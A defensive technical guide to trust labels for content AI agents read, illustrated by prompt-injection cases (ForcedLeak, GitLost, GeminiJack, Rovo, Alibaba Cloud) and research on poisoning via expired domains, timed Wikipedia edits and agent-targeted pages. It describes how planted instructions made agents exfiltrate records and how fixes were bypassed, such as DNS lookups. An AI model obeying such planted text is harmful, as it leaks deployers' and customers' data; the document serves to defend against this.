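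Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces an experimental feature that labels whatever an agent's tools return. In its example, the tool that reads a GitHub issue puts the title, body and author's name into one item and labels it untrusted, because the deployer doesn't control who writes issues. One label is enough for a new issue with one author, but for a ticket with 20 comments, a developer would want the tool to return 20 items, and the feature lets each have its own label.

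By default, the feature treats unlabelled tools as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label the ticket tool, every customer's text gets the highest trust label. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default. Labelling comments separately also helps little if the model reads the whole thread, because one untrusted comment makes the rest of the run untrusted. For separate labels to help, the assistant must be able to fetch only the employees' comments or keep the customer's text out of the main model's input.

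### ForcedLeak: a form that filled in customer records

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records. Its Web-to-Lead feature takes what members of the public type into a form on a company's website and saves it as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. In 2025 the security company Noma found that outsiders could use this feature to instruct Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The attacker put instructions in the form's description field. According to Information Security Buzz, they took effect when an employee later asked the agent about that lead.

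The employee had typed the question, and the answer came from the company's own database, so everything the employee could see was internal. The mistake was treating a record as the company's own text because the company stored it.

Noma reported the flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). By 8 September, Salesforce had re-secured an expired domain and begun restricting its agents' output to a list of trusted web addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* quotes Salesforce's description of its patches, which covers only where output may go. The page also includes advice to check existing leads for unusual submissions, which is sensible because restricting output doesn't remove planted text from the records.

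Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that a year later, Zenity Labs planted instructions through the same Web-to-Lead form and extracted company names and deal sizes through DNS lookups, which the list of trusted addresses didn't block. Zenity told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August. In both cases, the reported fix addressed how data left the system, but a stranger's description still went into a record that the agent would read. Labelling that field untrusted would have addressed how the instructions got in, provided that Salesforce also restricted what the agent could do after reading it.

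Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Noma's warning covered any organisation that used Agentforce with the form switched on. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, describes these organisations as ones that might have been affected, which is not evidence that any of them lost data.

### GitLost: a public issue that an insider seemed to send

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe in plain language what an AI agent should do when something happens in a repository. *GitLost* (Levi, Noma, July 2026) describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, posted a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

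The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. A GitHub automation assigned it, which started the agent. The agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment.

The issue looked internal for two reasons. The first was the job title, which appeared only in the body. In a real attack, GitHub's author field would have shown an account with no role in the organisation. The second was the assignment, which was made by a rule, so no employee needed to have read the issue. This is easier to miss because outsiders can't normally assign issues, and a team might reasonably think that an insider is behind a workflow triggered by assignment. The trigger and the text came from different sources, and the trust label has to be based on who wrote the text.

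Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the attack on its own repositories. The attack worked only because the workflow had both broad read access and permission to comment in public. The model refused the planted instruction when it stood alone, but complied after the researchers added one linking word that made the instruction look like part of a task already under way. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* had already described this attack route for the GitHub connector in May 2025.

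It is partly a matter of taste whether to call GitLost a flaw in GitHub's product or a badly configured workflow. GitHub's *Under the hood*, written before Noma's report, lists repository issues among the inputs that can trick an agent, and assumes that agents will try to read and write things they shouldn't. In GitHub's design, software checks the type, number and content of an agent's writes before they go through, for instance to catch secrets. However, a comment is a permitted type of write, and an ordinary project file needn't contain anything that looks like a secret. The article also promised controls based on the role of an item's author, which GitHub's integrity levels now provide.

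GitLost had no code fix as of July. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma suggested a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub hadn't added one. Forkast lists GitHub's recommendations, including giving each agent access to a single repository, limiting what workflows may post in public, and applying restrictions by author. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) gives similar advice from Noma, along with the rule that user-controlled content should never count as trusted instructions.

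A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that this rule can't work because the user's input is meant as an instruction. The objection is partly valid for issues and tickets, since people open them to get something done. Limiting the assistant to actions the ticket's author is already allowed to take answers most of the objection. The assistant may reply to a customer, or correct the customer's own address once they have logged in, but it may not show them another customer's account.

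### Recommended labels

The table below gives a starting label for each part of an email, ticket or issue. "Trusted" means trusted only for actions the author is allowed to direct.

Evidence for raising a label must show who wrote the text or that a particular statement in it is true. A DMARC pass, a favourable spam score and a long history of harmless mail aren't enough, because an attacker using a supplier's stolen password would have all three. Where possible, it is better to take information from the company's own records than to raise the label on the text that claims it. If Marta's invoice matches a purchase order, the assistant can take the amount and bank account from those records and leave her email untrusted.

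| Field or comment | Starting label | Evidence that would justify raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's domain, from the company's own server check | Trusted, as a fact about the domain only | None needed |
| Arrival time, from the company's own server | Trusted | None needed |
| Display name, subject, attachment's file name | Untrusted | None; look up the sender in the company's records instead |
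| Body of an outside email | Untrusted | An authorised employee confirms a particular statement through another channel |
| Body of a colleague's email | Untrusted | The company's server logged the colleague in, the colleague may direct the action, and the colleague wrote the text without pasting or an assistant's help |
| Quoted or forwarded text | Untrusted | The original is in the company's own mail store; use the original and its label |
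| Attachment | Untrusted | The file is identical to one in a store with a known writer set; use that file's label |
| Form field or customer's comment | Untrusted | An employee checks a particular statement against the company's records |
| Note written by an automatic rule | Lowest label of any text it copies | The note contains only fixed wording and record numbers |
| Employee's comment on a ticket | Trusted, if it contains no copied text | For copied text, the same evidence as for the original |
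| Outsider's public issue or comment | Untrusted | A maintainer approves that exact version; an edit cancels the approval |

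## Labelling shared wikis, internal documents and web pages

Wikis, shared drives and well-known websites are easy to overtrust because each carries one organisation's name, so staff treat its contents as that organisation's own text even when many people write in it. To label a page, a deployer has to establish who wrote the version the assistant is about to read. The page's address and list of current editors aren't enough to show this.

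### Current editors and past editors

Suppose the example company hires a web agency and gives one of the agency's designers a wiki account from 1 September to 31 October. On 14 October the designer edits the page on customer refunds. The account closes on schedule, and on 20 November an employee corrects a typo on the page. When the assistant reads the page in December, its access list contains only employees and its last listed editor is an employee, but the designer's text is still there.

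The access list determines who can change the page next. For the text already on it, the deployer needs the revision history. Let v be the version the assistant is about to read, and let b be the last version that a member of T, the group trusted to direct the assistant, checked in full. The writer set of v is then

W(v) = everyone who edited the page after b + everyone whose text those edits copied in + everyone who can write to content that v embeds

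The page is trusted if every member of W(v) is in T. If nobody has ever checked the page, the count starts with its first version.

If the finance manager checked the refund page in August, W(v) contains the designer and the employee. The designer is outside T, so the page is untrusted, and closing the designer's account doesn't change that. The page becomes trusted again once somebody in T compares the August version with the current one and accepts the differences. The comparison has to include deletions, because an outsider who removed the sentence requiring a manager's approval for large refunds would change what the assistant does.

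When there is no usable edit history, the right fallback is to count everyone who had permission to write, as Costa and colleagues do. The deployer then needs a log of permission changes, because today's access list leaves out people who have since lost access, such as a former designer. Counting permissions is also much stricter than using the edit history. If the designer is untrusted and could edit 3,000 pages but changed only 40, permissions alone make all 3,000 untrusted, while the edit history reduces that to 40.

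Copying a page often starts a new edit history under the copier's name, and moving a wiki to new software can attribute every old page to the account that ran the import. In either case, the indexing software should carry over the old history or treat the page as unchecked.

### Writers who don't appear in the history

Access lists mostly name groups, so someone has to check who belongs to each one. A group called "all staff" may include contractors, guests from a partner company, and people who have left. If an edit link works for anyone who has it, the set of possible writers is unlimited, because people forward links. A padlock on a page also needs checking, because it may mean that only certain people can read the page, which affects the confidentiality label rather than the trust label.

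A wiki page can display embedded content, such as a live spreadsheet, a list of recent tickets or a paragraph synchronised from another page. When somebody edits the spreadsheet, the wiki page shows the new text but usually gets no new version of its own, so the page's history doesn't show the edit. The software therefore has to look up the writers of each embedded item when it fetches the page, and either label each item separately or give the whole page the lowest label among them.

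A page that an AI agent wrote takes its label from what the agent read before writing it. If nobody recorded what the agent read, the page is untrusted.

The problem on a shared drive is files that outsiders own. An employee's search usually covers everything shared with that employee, and an outside owner can keep editing a file after sharing it. Before trusting a file, the software should check that its owner is in the company's directory and that nobody outside the company has had edit rights since the last check.

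### GeminiJack: a shared document in company search

Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, can search an organisation's mail, calendars and documents. In 2025 the security company Noma found that an outsider could plant instructions in any of them. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes Noma's example, in which the attacker shares a Google document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later asks for the company's budgets, Gemini retrieves the document and follows its instructions while also answering the question.

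According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the planted text contained instructions for Gemini to search for sensitive terms and put the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser sent the data when it loaded the image. A calendar event or an email could contain the same instructions.

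The wrong assumption was about the data sources. Administrators choose in advance which sources Gemini may search, and Gemini can then search them whenever an employee asks a question. This choice only determines what Gemini can read. It doesn't make the content trustworthy, because anyone able to share a file with an employee could still add to what Gemini would find.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. It changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and fully separated the two products. These changes address the cause more directly than the fixes for ForcedLeak, which only restricted where data could go. But Infosecurity Magazine's list of changes doesn't mention treating documents that outsiders can edit separately, so deployers can't assume that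 the product now does this.

### Rovo: an uploaded file and a misleading switch

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks and tickets, and Confluence, a company wiki. Its assistant, Rovo, reads both, along with connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. In August 2026 the security company PromptArmor published a way to steal data through Rovo.

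PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which an employee uploads a file, perhaps one found online, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the file make Rovo collect tickets and Confluence pages, append their contents to a web address on the attacker's site, and open that address. The attacker reads the data in the site's logs. Rovo does not ask for approval before opening the address, and an employee who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested ticket updates.

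An employee uploaded the file but may not have written it. The other mistake was to rely on the setting that turns off web search for the whole organisation. The attack still worked with web search off, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses. An administrator who had turned off web search could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer had any contact with the web.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) disputes this because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request. PromptArmor also lists support tickets and connected services as possible entry points, but its published demonstration used only the file.

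PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May, received a case number, followed up twice, and published on 5 August after hearing nothing more. Three days later The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed it. On 8 July Atlassian had fixed a different flaw that Varonis, another security company, had found. In that attack a link opened Rovo with the attacker's request already filled in, and one click ran it with the employee's permissions. A label on retrieved content would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker's words arrived as the user's own message. Neither security company reported an attack on a real organisation.

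### One domain, many writers

A trust label for a whole domain applies equally to everything published there. A news site can hold staff articles, readers' comments, advertisements and uploaded files under one domain name. A software company may publish its documentation on the same domain as a forum where anyone can post.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of a public web crawl from October 2025, some 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 hosts. The site's operator had written them on 179 hosts. On the other 106 (37%), they came from someone else. On 81 of these, a user had written them in a comment or post, and on 25 the author was someone whose material the site published, such as an employer with a job advertisement. Those 25 hosts alone had 2,058 affected pages, an average of 82 each,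 and a single entry on a domain allowlist would admit all of a host's pages.

These figures show who can write content, but they overstate the danger. Many of the instructions were meant to keep AI scrapers away. In a larger collection of 15,387 instructions, which included two other sources, only 13 were meant to extract data.

Restricting the allowlist to popular sites only partly helps. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted text among the 10,000 most popular domains, but job boards, web hosts and shops had elevated rates even among some of the higher ranks. A company assistant that compares suppliers or screens applicants would need to read such sites.

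Whether an advertiser belongs to a page's writer set depends on how the assistant fetches the page. Advertising networks usually insert their text when a browser loads the page, so a plain download often misses it, while a tool that runs a full browser may pass it to the model. A deployer who switches from plain downloads to a full browser can therefore add advertisers to the writer set without changing the list of sites.

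The publisher's own text can also be reliable for one question and not another. In *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026) score each page against the question asked, because a vendor may state its own specifications accurately and still have a stake in a comparison with competitors. They studied undisclosed commercial interests, not attackers, but their rule for missing provenance suits trust labels well. They send such pages to a reviewer instead of counting them as safe. In their audit of 200 web pages, 14 fell under this rule because the page was unavailable, wrong or partly behind a paywall.

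### Expired and compromised domains

Domain names are rented, so if the holder stops paying, someone else can take over the name. Every link and allowlist entry that mentions it then points to the new holder's text.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of the datasets used to train image models an attacker could control by buying expired domains. Many of those datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh, so the images can change after the list is published. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.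 COYO-700M, released during their work, had 0.1% of its images on expired domains on its first day, and those domains could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

They checked whether someone had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release, and found no attack. Six of the ten datasets later added hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had none.

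A domain allowlist has the same weakness as those datasets. In the later ForcedLeak case, which involved an AI agent, Salesforce had to re-secure an expired domain that was still on its list of trusted addresses. The researchers' search suggests a simple safeguard. An operator could compare each domain's registration date with the date it joined the allowlist and suspend any entry whose registration is newer. This check won't reveal a compromised site, because an attacker who breaks into a supplier's web server can change the text without changing the domain's owner, registration or certificate.

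### Edits timed to the crawler

Carlini and colleagues also studied an attacker who controls a page for only a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo vandalism quickly, but people who train models use snapshots of the site. Snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate, to within about 30 minutes, when a given article would be copied. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from Wikipedia soon afterwards.

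"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in the other languages it examines. The estimates are based on records of past edits, not a test attack. The paper acknowledges that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures. However, someone interested in a single article could try repeatedly.

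A retrieval index is also a snapshot. If the company's crawler copies public pages at 2:00 each morning, an edit made at 1:50 stays in the index until the next crawl, even if a volunteer removes it a few hours later. Unlike Wikipedia, the company doesn't publish its schedule, but anyone whose site it crawls can find the times of its visits in their own logs. The researchers' remedy applies here too. On their data, holding a snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. The company would index text only after it had stood for a day without a revert, so its index would be a day behind the news.

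The delay only helps if someone recognises the edit as malicious. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a method for writing passages that are meant to be retrieved and to read naturally. Three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience judged 78% of its passages likely to survive a first review, against 34% and 12% for two older methods. The test used only 50 passages per method, and nobody posted them. The volunteers also saw no account names or edit histories, which real patrollers would have.

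Research has also moved from training data to assistants that search the web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three open-source research agents by inserting poisoned user posts into their search results. For the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, the researchers could examine only which sources the agents retrieved and cited, because a full test would have meant publishing poisoned text on the live web. They expect less exposure on topics where official sources dominate, such as government health pages.

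### Pages that differ for AI agents

A server can send one page to a person's browser and a different one to an AI agent, because the request usually identifies the software that made it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their crawl data would miss instructions shown only to particular agents.

*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case that came to light in the first week of December 2026. A developer was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent when some calls began to return a block of English text addressed to the agent, with a request for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the agent's model and the instructions the agent was working under. The server, which had a valid certificate, returned this text only when a call carried the tool's exact identifying string, and returned ordinary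 errors when the string was slightly changed.

Alibaba Cloud said this was a measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such text as prompts. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. He tested from a single machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company's statement confirms that it had been returning such text. An allowlist would have passed the text because it came over an authenticated connection from a supplier the customer was paying. Someone checking the same address in a browser would not have seen it.

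### Allowlists by domain, path and snapshot

An allowlist can name a whole domain, a path within it (such as the documentation section), or a particular copy of a page that the publisher has signed or a company employee has reviewed. The table shows what each kind of entry lets through.

| Allowlist entry | Reader's comment | New owner or intruder | Special version for AI agents | Hostile text by the publisher |
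|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| Path | Gets through if it shares the article's address | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| Publisher's signature | Stopped if the publisher signs only its own text | Stopped unless they also have the signing key | Gets through if the publisher signed it | Gets through |
| Reviewed copy | Stopped if the reviewer removes it | Stopped if it came after the review | Stopped if the model reads the reviewed copy | Stopped if the reviewer notices it |

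Domain allowlists are still worth having. An allowlist would have kept out both sites that Zscaler found, including the fake DeBank site on a lookalike domain, because nobody would have listed them. But being on the list should only make a page eligible for retrieval, since it isn't evidence for a trusted label.

Labelling by URL path works well when a site keeps its forum and its documentation under separate paths. A path doesn't separate an article from the comments beneath it, so the software has to extract the article's text and discard the rest. It should also check the final address after any redirect.

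Of the kinds of entry in the table, only a reviewed copy can justify a trusted label. Approving a copy is a form of endorsement, so the approval should name the task it covers. The reviewer must read the text the model will receive rather than the page in a browser, because about 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in places a browser doesn't display, such as response headers, code comments and metadata.

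Reviewed copies of web pages have to be kept up to date. A stored hash shows when the live page has changed, but most changes are harmless. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded an image dataset again after five years, 2.9 million of its images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A web page with a date or a rotating banner may fail this check at every visit, so it makes more sense to hash the extracted text. Even then, reviewed copies suit a supplier's technical manual much better than its price list, which changes more often.

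### What a content signature proves

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a publisher or device attach a signed record to a file. The record can state who made the file, with which tools, and what edits followed. It includes a hash of the content, and the signer signs it with a private key. Software that trusts the signer's certificate can then confirm that the holder of that key signed this record for this content, and that neither has changed since.

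A reader still doesn't know whether the statements in the record are true or who supplied the signed text. A newspaper could sign a page that includes a reader's letter, and the letter would carry the newspaper's signature. A missing signature means little, because many services strip such records when they process an upload. In practice, the standard matters more for photographs and video than for the wiki pages and web text that the company assistant mostly reads.

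A valid signature can replace the domain as evidence of who published a file, and is better evidence because it stays with the file when the file moves. The deployer still has to decide whether that publisher belongs in T for the action in question. Alibaba Cloud's responses were also authentic, although the evidence of this was a connection certificate rather than a C2PA signature.

### Recommended labels

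As with email and tickets, "trusted" here means trusted only for actions that the page's writers are allowed to direct.

| Case | Starting label | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked finance policy page with 12 editors and nothing embedded | Trusted for finance actions | An outside editor, a new embed or pasted text makes it untrusted until someone checks it |
| General wiki page with a complete history of employees' edits and no outside text | Trusted for actions any employee may direct | A connector or an AI agent that brings in outside text makes it untrusted |
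| Wiki page that a contractor could edit until last month | Untrusted | The history shows no edit by the contractor, or somebody in T has compared the versions and accepted the changes |
| Document or calendar event that an outsider owns | Untrusted | An employee reviews the text and saves it as a company file that only employees can edit |
| Supplier's documentation on the public web | Untrusted, even if the domain is on the allowlist | Somebody in T approves a stored copy for a named task; the live page stays untrusted |
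| Open forum | Untrusted | Nothing raises the label of a thread; check the particular claim against a source with known writers |

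## Choosing the levels, the unit that carries a label and the default

Every label recommended so far has been either "trusted" or "untrusted". A deployer who builds labels into software must decide whether two values are enough, how much text one label should cover, and how to treat unlabelled content.

### Two values, a scale or a set of writers

An assistant often combines several pieces of content, so it needs a rule for labelling the result. Suppose the company assistant works out a new delivery date from a page in the wiki's finance section and an email from Marta at the freight supplier. The email has no quoted thread or attachment.

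If labels have two values, content that combines several sources is untrusted when any of the sources is. If labels form an ordered scale, the combined content gets the lowest level among its sources. If each label is a set of writers, it gets the union of the sets, as in Costa and colleagues' scheme.

On the scale, the company might give 3 to text by finance staff, 2 to text by other employees, 1 to text from known suppliers and 0 to everything else, and require a label of at least 1 to change a delivery date.

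| Scheme | Finance page | Marta's email | Combined label | Can the result change the date of her company's delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | No |
| Ordered scale | 3 | 1 | min(3, 1) = 1 | Yes, but so can an email from any other known supplier |
| Writer set | 12 finance editors | Anyone who can send from the supplier's domain | Both groups | Yes, and other suppliers' emails can't |

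The two-value label blocks a change that Marta's company is entitled to request. The scale allows it, but also lets one freight company reschedule another's deliveries, because all known suppliers share a level. A scale also has to rank everyone. If finance staff can change bank details but not contract terms, and the legal team can change contract terms but not bank details, neither team belongs above the other.

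Writer sets avoid both problems, but the software has to identify the writers. They also stop helping once the assistant reads open content such as a public web page, because the writer set then includes everyone, the scale drops to 0, and all the schemes block the change.

A deployer can turn a writer set into a two-value label by comparing it with T, the group trusted to direct the action, but can't recover the writers from the word "untrusted". So it makes sense to store the writers wherever a source records them, and compute the label when an action needs it. Where that is too much work, a short scale is a reasonable substitute, as long as each level changes what the assistant may do.

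These combining rules go back to the 1970s. In one of the policies that Kenneth Biba of MITRE proposed in 1977, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, which is the minimum of the two. Dorothy Denning had published a more general model in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, so any two labels have a single mildest label that is at least as strict as both. Anything computed from two inputs gets that label. In the three schemes, this rule gives "untrusted", the minimum and the union respectively.

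Denning's model covers confidentiality too, except that sets of readers shrink where sets of writers grow. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent reads one email that Alex and Priya can see and another that Alex and Marco can see. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, write both rules as one formula, where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the trust level:

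(R, t) combined with (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

They prove that a conversation's label can only stay the same or get stricter under this rule. It can change at most once with two trust values and at most three times with the four-level scale.

### How much text one label covers

A label can cover a whole source, a document, a field or a passage. Marta's invoice email shows the difference between labelling a document and labelling a field. Its arrival time comes from the company's own server, but its body comes from outside. If the mailbox tool returns both as one item with one label, the whole item is labelled untrusted, including the arrival time. The assistant then can't record by itself that the invoice came in before the deadline. A developer who wants this feature may be tempted to mark the whole item trusted, which would make the assistant trust the body too.

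If each field has its own label, the software can fetch only the time, compare it with the deadline and update the record. The body never affects the result, so the result stays trusted.

Labelling the whole mailbox takes less work, but it makes even the employee's own sent mail untrusted. Labelling by passage helps when one field has several authors. If someone pastes a customer's complaint into a long wiki page, a single label makes the whole page untrusted, while passage labels can mark only the complaint as untrusted. But the software then needs a record of who wrote each passage, which on most wikis it would have to reconstruct from the edit history.

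FIDES, the experimental labelling feature in Microsoft's Agent Framework, supports several of these units. Its documentation lists three ways to set a label, in order of priority. A developer can label each item a tool returns, give the whole tool one label, or let the output inherit the combined label of the tool's inputs. Inheritance suits a tool that summarises or translates, since a summary of untrusted text should also be untrusted.

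A label on a tool overrides the one its output would otherwise inherit, so tool labels are easy to misuse. If a developer labels the translation tool trusted because the company wrote it, its translation of a stranger's untrusted email will be labeled trusted. Tool labels belong on tools that bring in new content, such as web search.

Microsoft has also designed a label format for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A label can apply to a whole result or to any field inside it. A field without its own label takes the label of whatever contains it, and a container without one takes its label from its contents. In one example, an agent's request to post in a Teams channel is untrusted and public as a whole, but the message text inside it is trusted and only two people may read it. Microsoft and GitHub have added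 coarser labels to GitHub's MCP server, one for each result.

A field that accepts only a few values can still hold a false one. A customer who picks "urgent" from a list on the ticket form can't hide an instruction there, but the ticket may not be urgent. Kravchenko and colleagues let an agent extract such values from untrusted pages, and warn that checking the format doesn't make the value true. The deployer has to decide separately whether to treat it as trusted.

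### What happens when nobody sets a label

Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of how FIDES treats unlabelled tools. It announced on 20 May 2026 that the default was trusted and public, but its documentation in June listed the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. Microsoft may have changed the default after asking users about it, or one account may be wrong.

Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Microsoft's release notes, lists many changes to FIDES between October and 13 November but none to this default. The latest of those releases makes FIDES classify unlabelled messages conservatively when it replays them from a stored conversation. But the notes don't establish how an installed copy treats a tool that someone forgot to label, so a deployer should explicitly set the default to untrusted, which takes one option,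 and then test it with an unlabelled tool.

The test is worth doing even if you trust the documentation, because the documented rules overlap. Microsoft says in one place that unlabelled tool output takes the default, and in another that it inherits its label from the tool's inputs. A single content item without a label counts as trusted and public, on the assumption that a developer wrote it. Suppose the ticket tool returns 20 comments and a bug leaves one without a label. Microsoft doesn't explain whether that comment gets the default for tools or the default for items, which are opposites.

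Suppose a developer connects the company's shared calendar and forgets to label it. If the default label is "trusted", nothing looks wrong until a stranger sends an invitation containing instructions and the assistant acts on them.

If the default is untrusted, the assistant refuses or asks for approval the first time an employee asks it to change a record because of a calendar entry. The employee complains, and the developer adds the label. This is clearly the better way to discover a missing label, but a team that connects 30 tools and labels five of them may see so many refusals that somebody switches the default to trusted. Microsoft recommends a trusted default only for a closed set of fully vetted tools.

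Both of Microsoft's accounts have the same weakness on confidentiality, since they default to "public", the least protective value. In the company's running example, an agent that sorts GitHub issues has one tool that reads files and another that posts public comments. The first tool labels files private, so FIDES refuses to post their contents. If the developer had forgotten that label, the files would count as public and the confidentiality check would pass, even for a file of passwords. The untrusted default might not stop the comment either, because the comment tool declares a limit only on confidentiality.

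FIDES has a separate option for the confidentiality default. Microsoft also suggests inferring labels from what a tool does: results are private if the tool requires a login and untrusted if it reaches the open world. The company assistant's mailbox, tickets and wiki all require a login, so "untrusted and private" is the safer default for it. With that default, results from an unlabelled tool that looks up public opening hours couldn't be used in a public reply until someone labelled the tool, which seems a minor drawback.

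### Leaving the label unknown until it matters

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues instead treat an unlabelled source as "unknown", which they don't place between "trusted" and "suspicious" on the scale. If they did, a rule that accepted the middle level would also accept an unlabelled source that later turned out to be a stranger's.

The conversation instead carries a partial label, which consists of the combined label of everything known and a list of the sources whose labels are missing. With the forgotten calendar, it would work like this:

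1. The assistant reads an event. The software leaves the known part of the label alone and adds the calendar to the list.
2. The assistant compares the event with a wiki page. No rule needs the calendar's label for this, so work continues.
3. The assistant tries to email a supplier about the event. This action has a minimum trust level, so the software now needs the missing label.
4. The software runs a function that the deployer has registered for the purpose, which APPA calls a cast. It might look up the event's organiser in the staff directory. The label it returns can't be more permissive than a ceiling the deployer set in advance.
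5. The software combines the new label with the known part and checks the action. If the deployer hasn't registered a function, or the function fails, the check fails too, and the software reports that the label was never established.

An untrusted default would also have stopped the email if nothing more were known about the calendar. If the event turns out to be a colleague's, APPA can let the email go, but an untrusted default would still block it because the conversation became untrusted at the first step and stays that way. APPA's error message is also more useful to the developer, who learns that a label is missing and not just that a rule refused the action.

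Partial labeling is only as reliable as the casts. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any check that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones, provided every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. A directory lookup breaks that condition if it mistakes a guest account for an employee, and the ceiling only limits how wrong the lookup's answer can be. Their main test results are for APPA as a whole, so it's unclear how much the partial labels contribute.

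### GitHub's five levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case, applies an ordered scale to real repositories. GitHub sorts issues, pull requests, comments and commits into five levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What starts there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository rather than from someone's copy; everything in private repositories; trusted bots |
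| Unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Content by everyone else |
| Blocked | Content by users the team has blocked |

GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends a minimum level of "approved" or "merged" for workflows that change code. The guide's triage workflow lowers the default for public repositories from "approved" to "unapproved", because an agent that sorts bug reports has to read those from the public. A minimum level of "none" suits spam detection, where the agent needs to see everything and shouldn't change anything directly.

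An attacker could easily move from "none" to "unapproved". GitHub describes contributors as people who have had a pull request merged before, so one spelling correction could be enough. First-time contributors qualify without a previously merged pull request. Anyone can write content that gets merged, so the "merged" label depends on whether a reviewer noticed anything wrong.

A team can move items away from their starting level. GitHub applies the first of these rules that fits:

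1. If the author is on the list of blocked users, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it drops to "none". This is an ordinary issue label, the kind people use to sort issues, that the team has chosen for the purpose.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the item rises to at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, it also rises to at least "approved".
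5. Otherwise it keeps its starting level.

For example, a stranger's bug report starts at "none" and rises to "approved" when a maintainer adds an approval label. If a colleague then adds a refusal label, the report drops back to "none" even though the approval label is still there.

Teams can also let reactions change an item's trust level. A thumbs-up or heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises the item to "approved", and a thumbs-down lowers it to "none". Reactions work on single comments, which can't carry issue labels, so a maintainer can approve one useful comment in a long thread. According to GitHub Next, the thumbs-down takes precedence if maintainers disagree.

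GitHub checks who left a reaction, but its published rule for approval labels depends only on whether the label is present. Strangers normally can't add labels to an issue, but a triage agent adds them after reading the stranger's text. GitHub Next gives "triaged" as an example of an approval label, and a triage agent might well add that label. An instruction planted in an issue could then cause the agent to approve that issue. Teams should choose an approval label that no automated workflow is allowed to apply.

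The lists also don't apply to setup steps, which can fetch GitHub content before the agent starts. At that stage the filter applies only the minimum level and the choice of repositories. If an attacker takes over a member's account and the team adds it to the blocked users, a setup step could still fetch that account's comments, because they start at "approved". The step could then save them in a file that the agent reads later.

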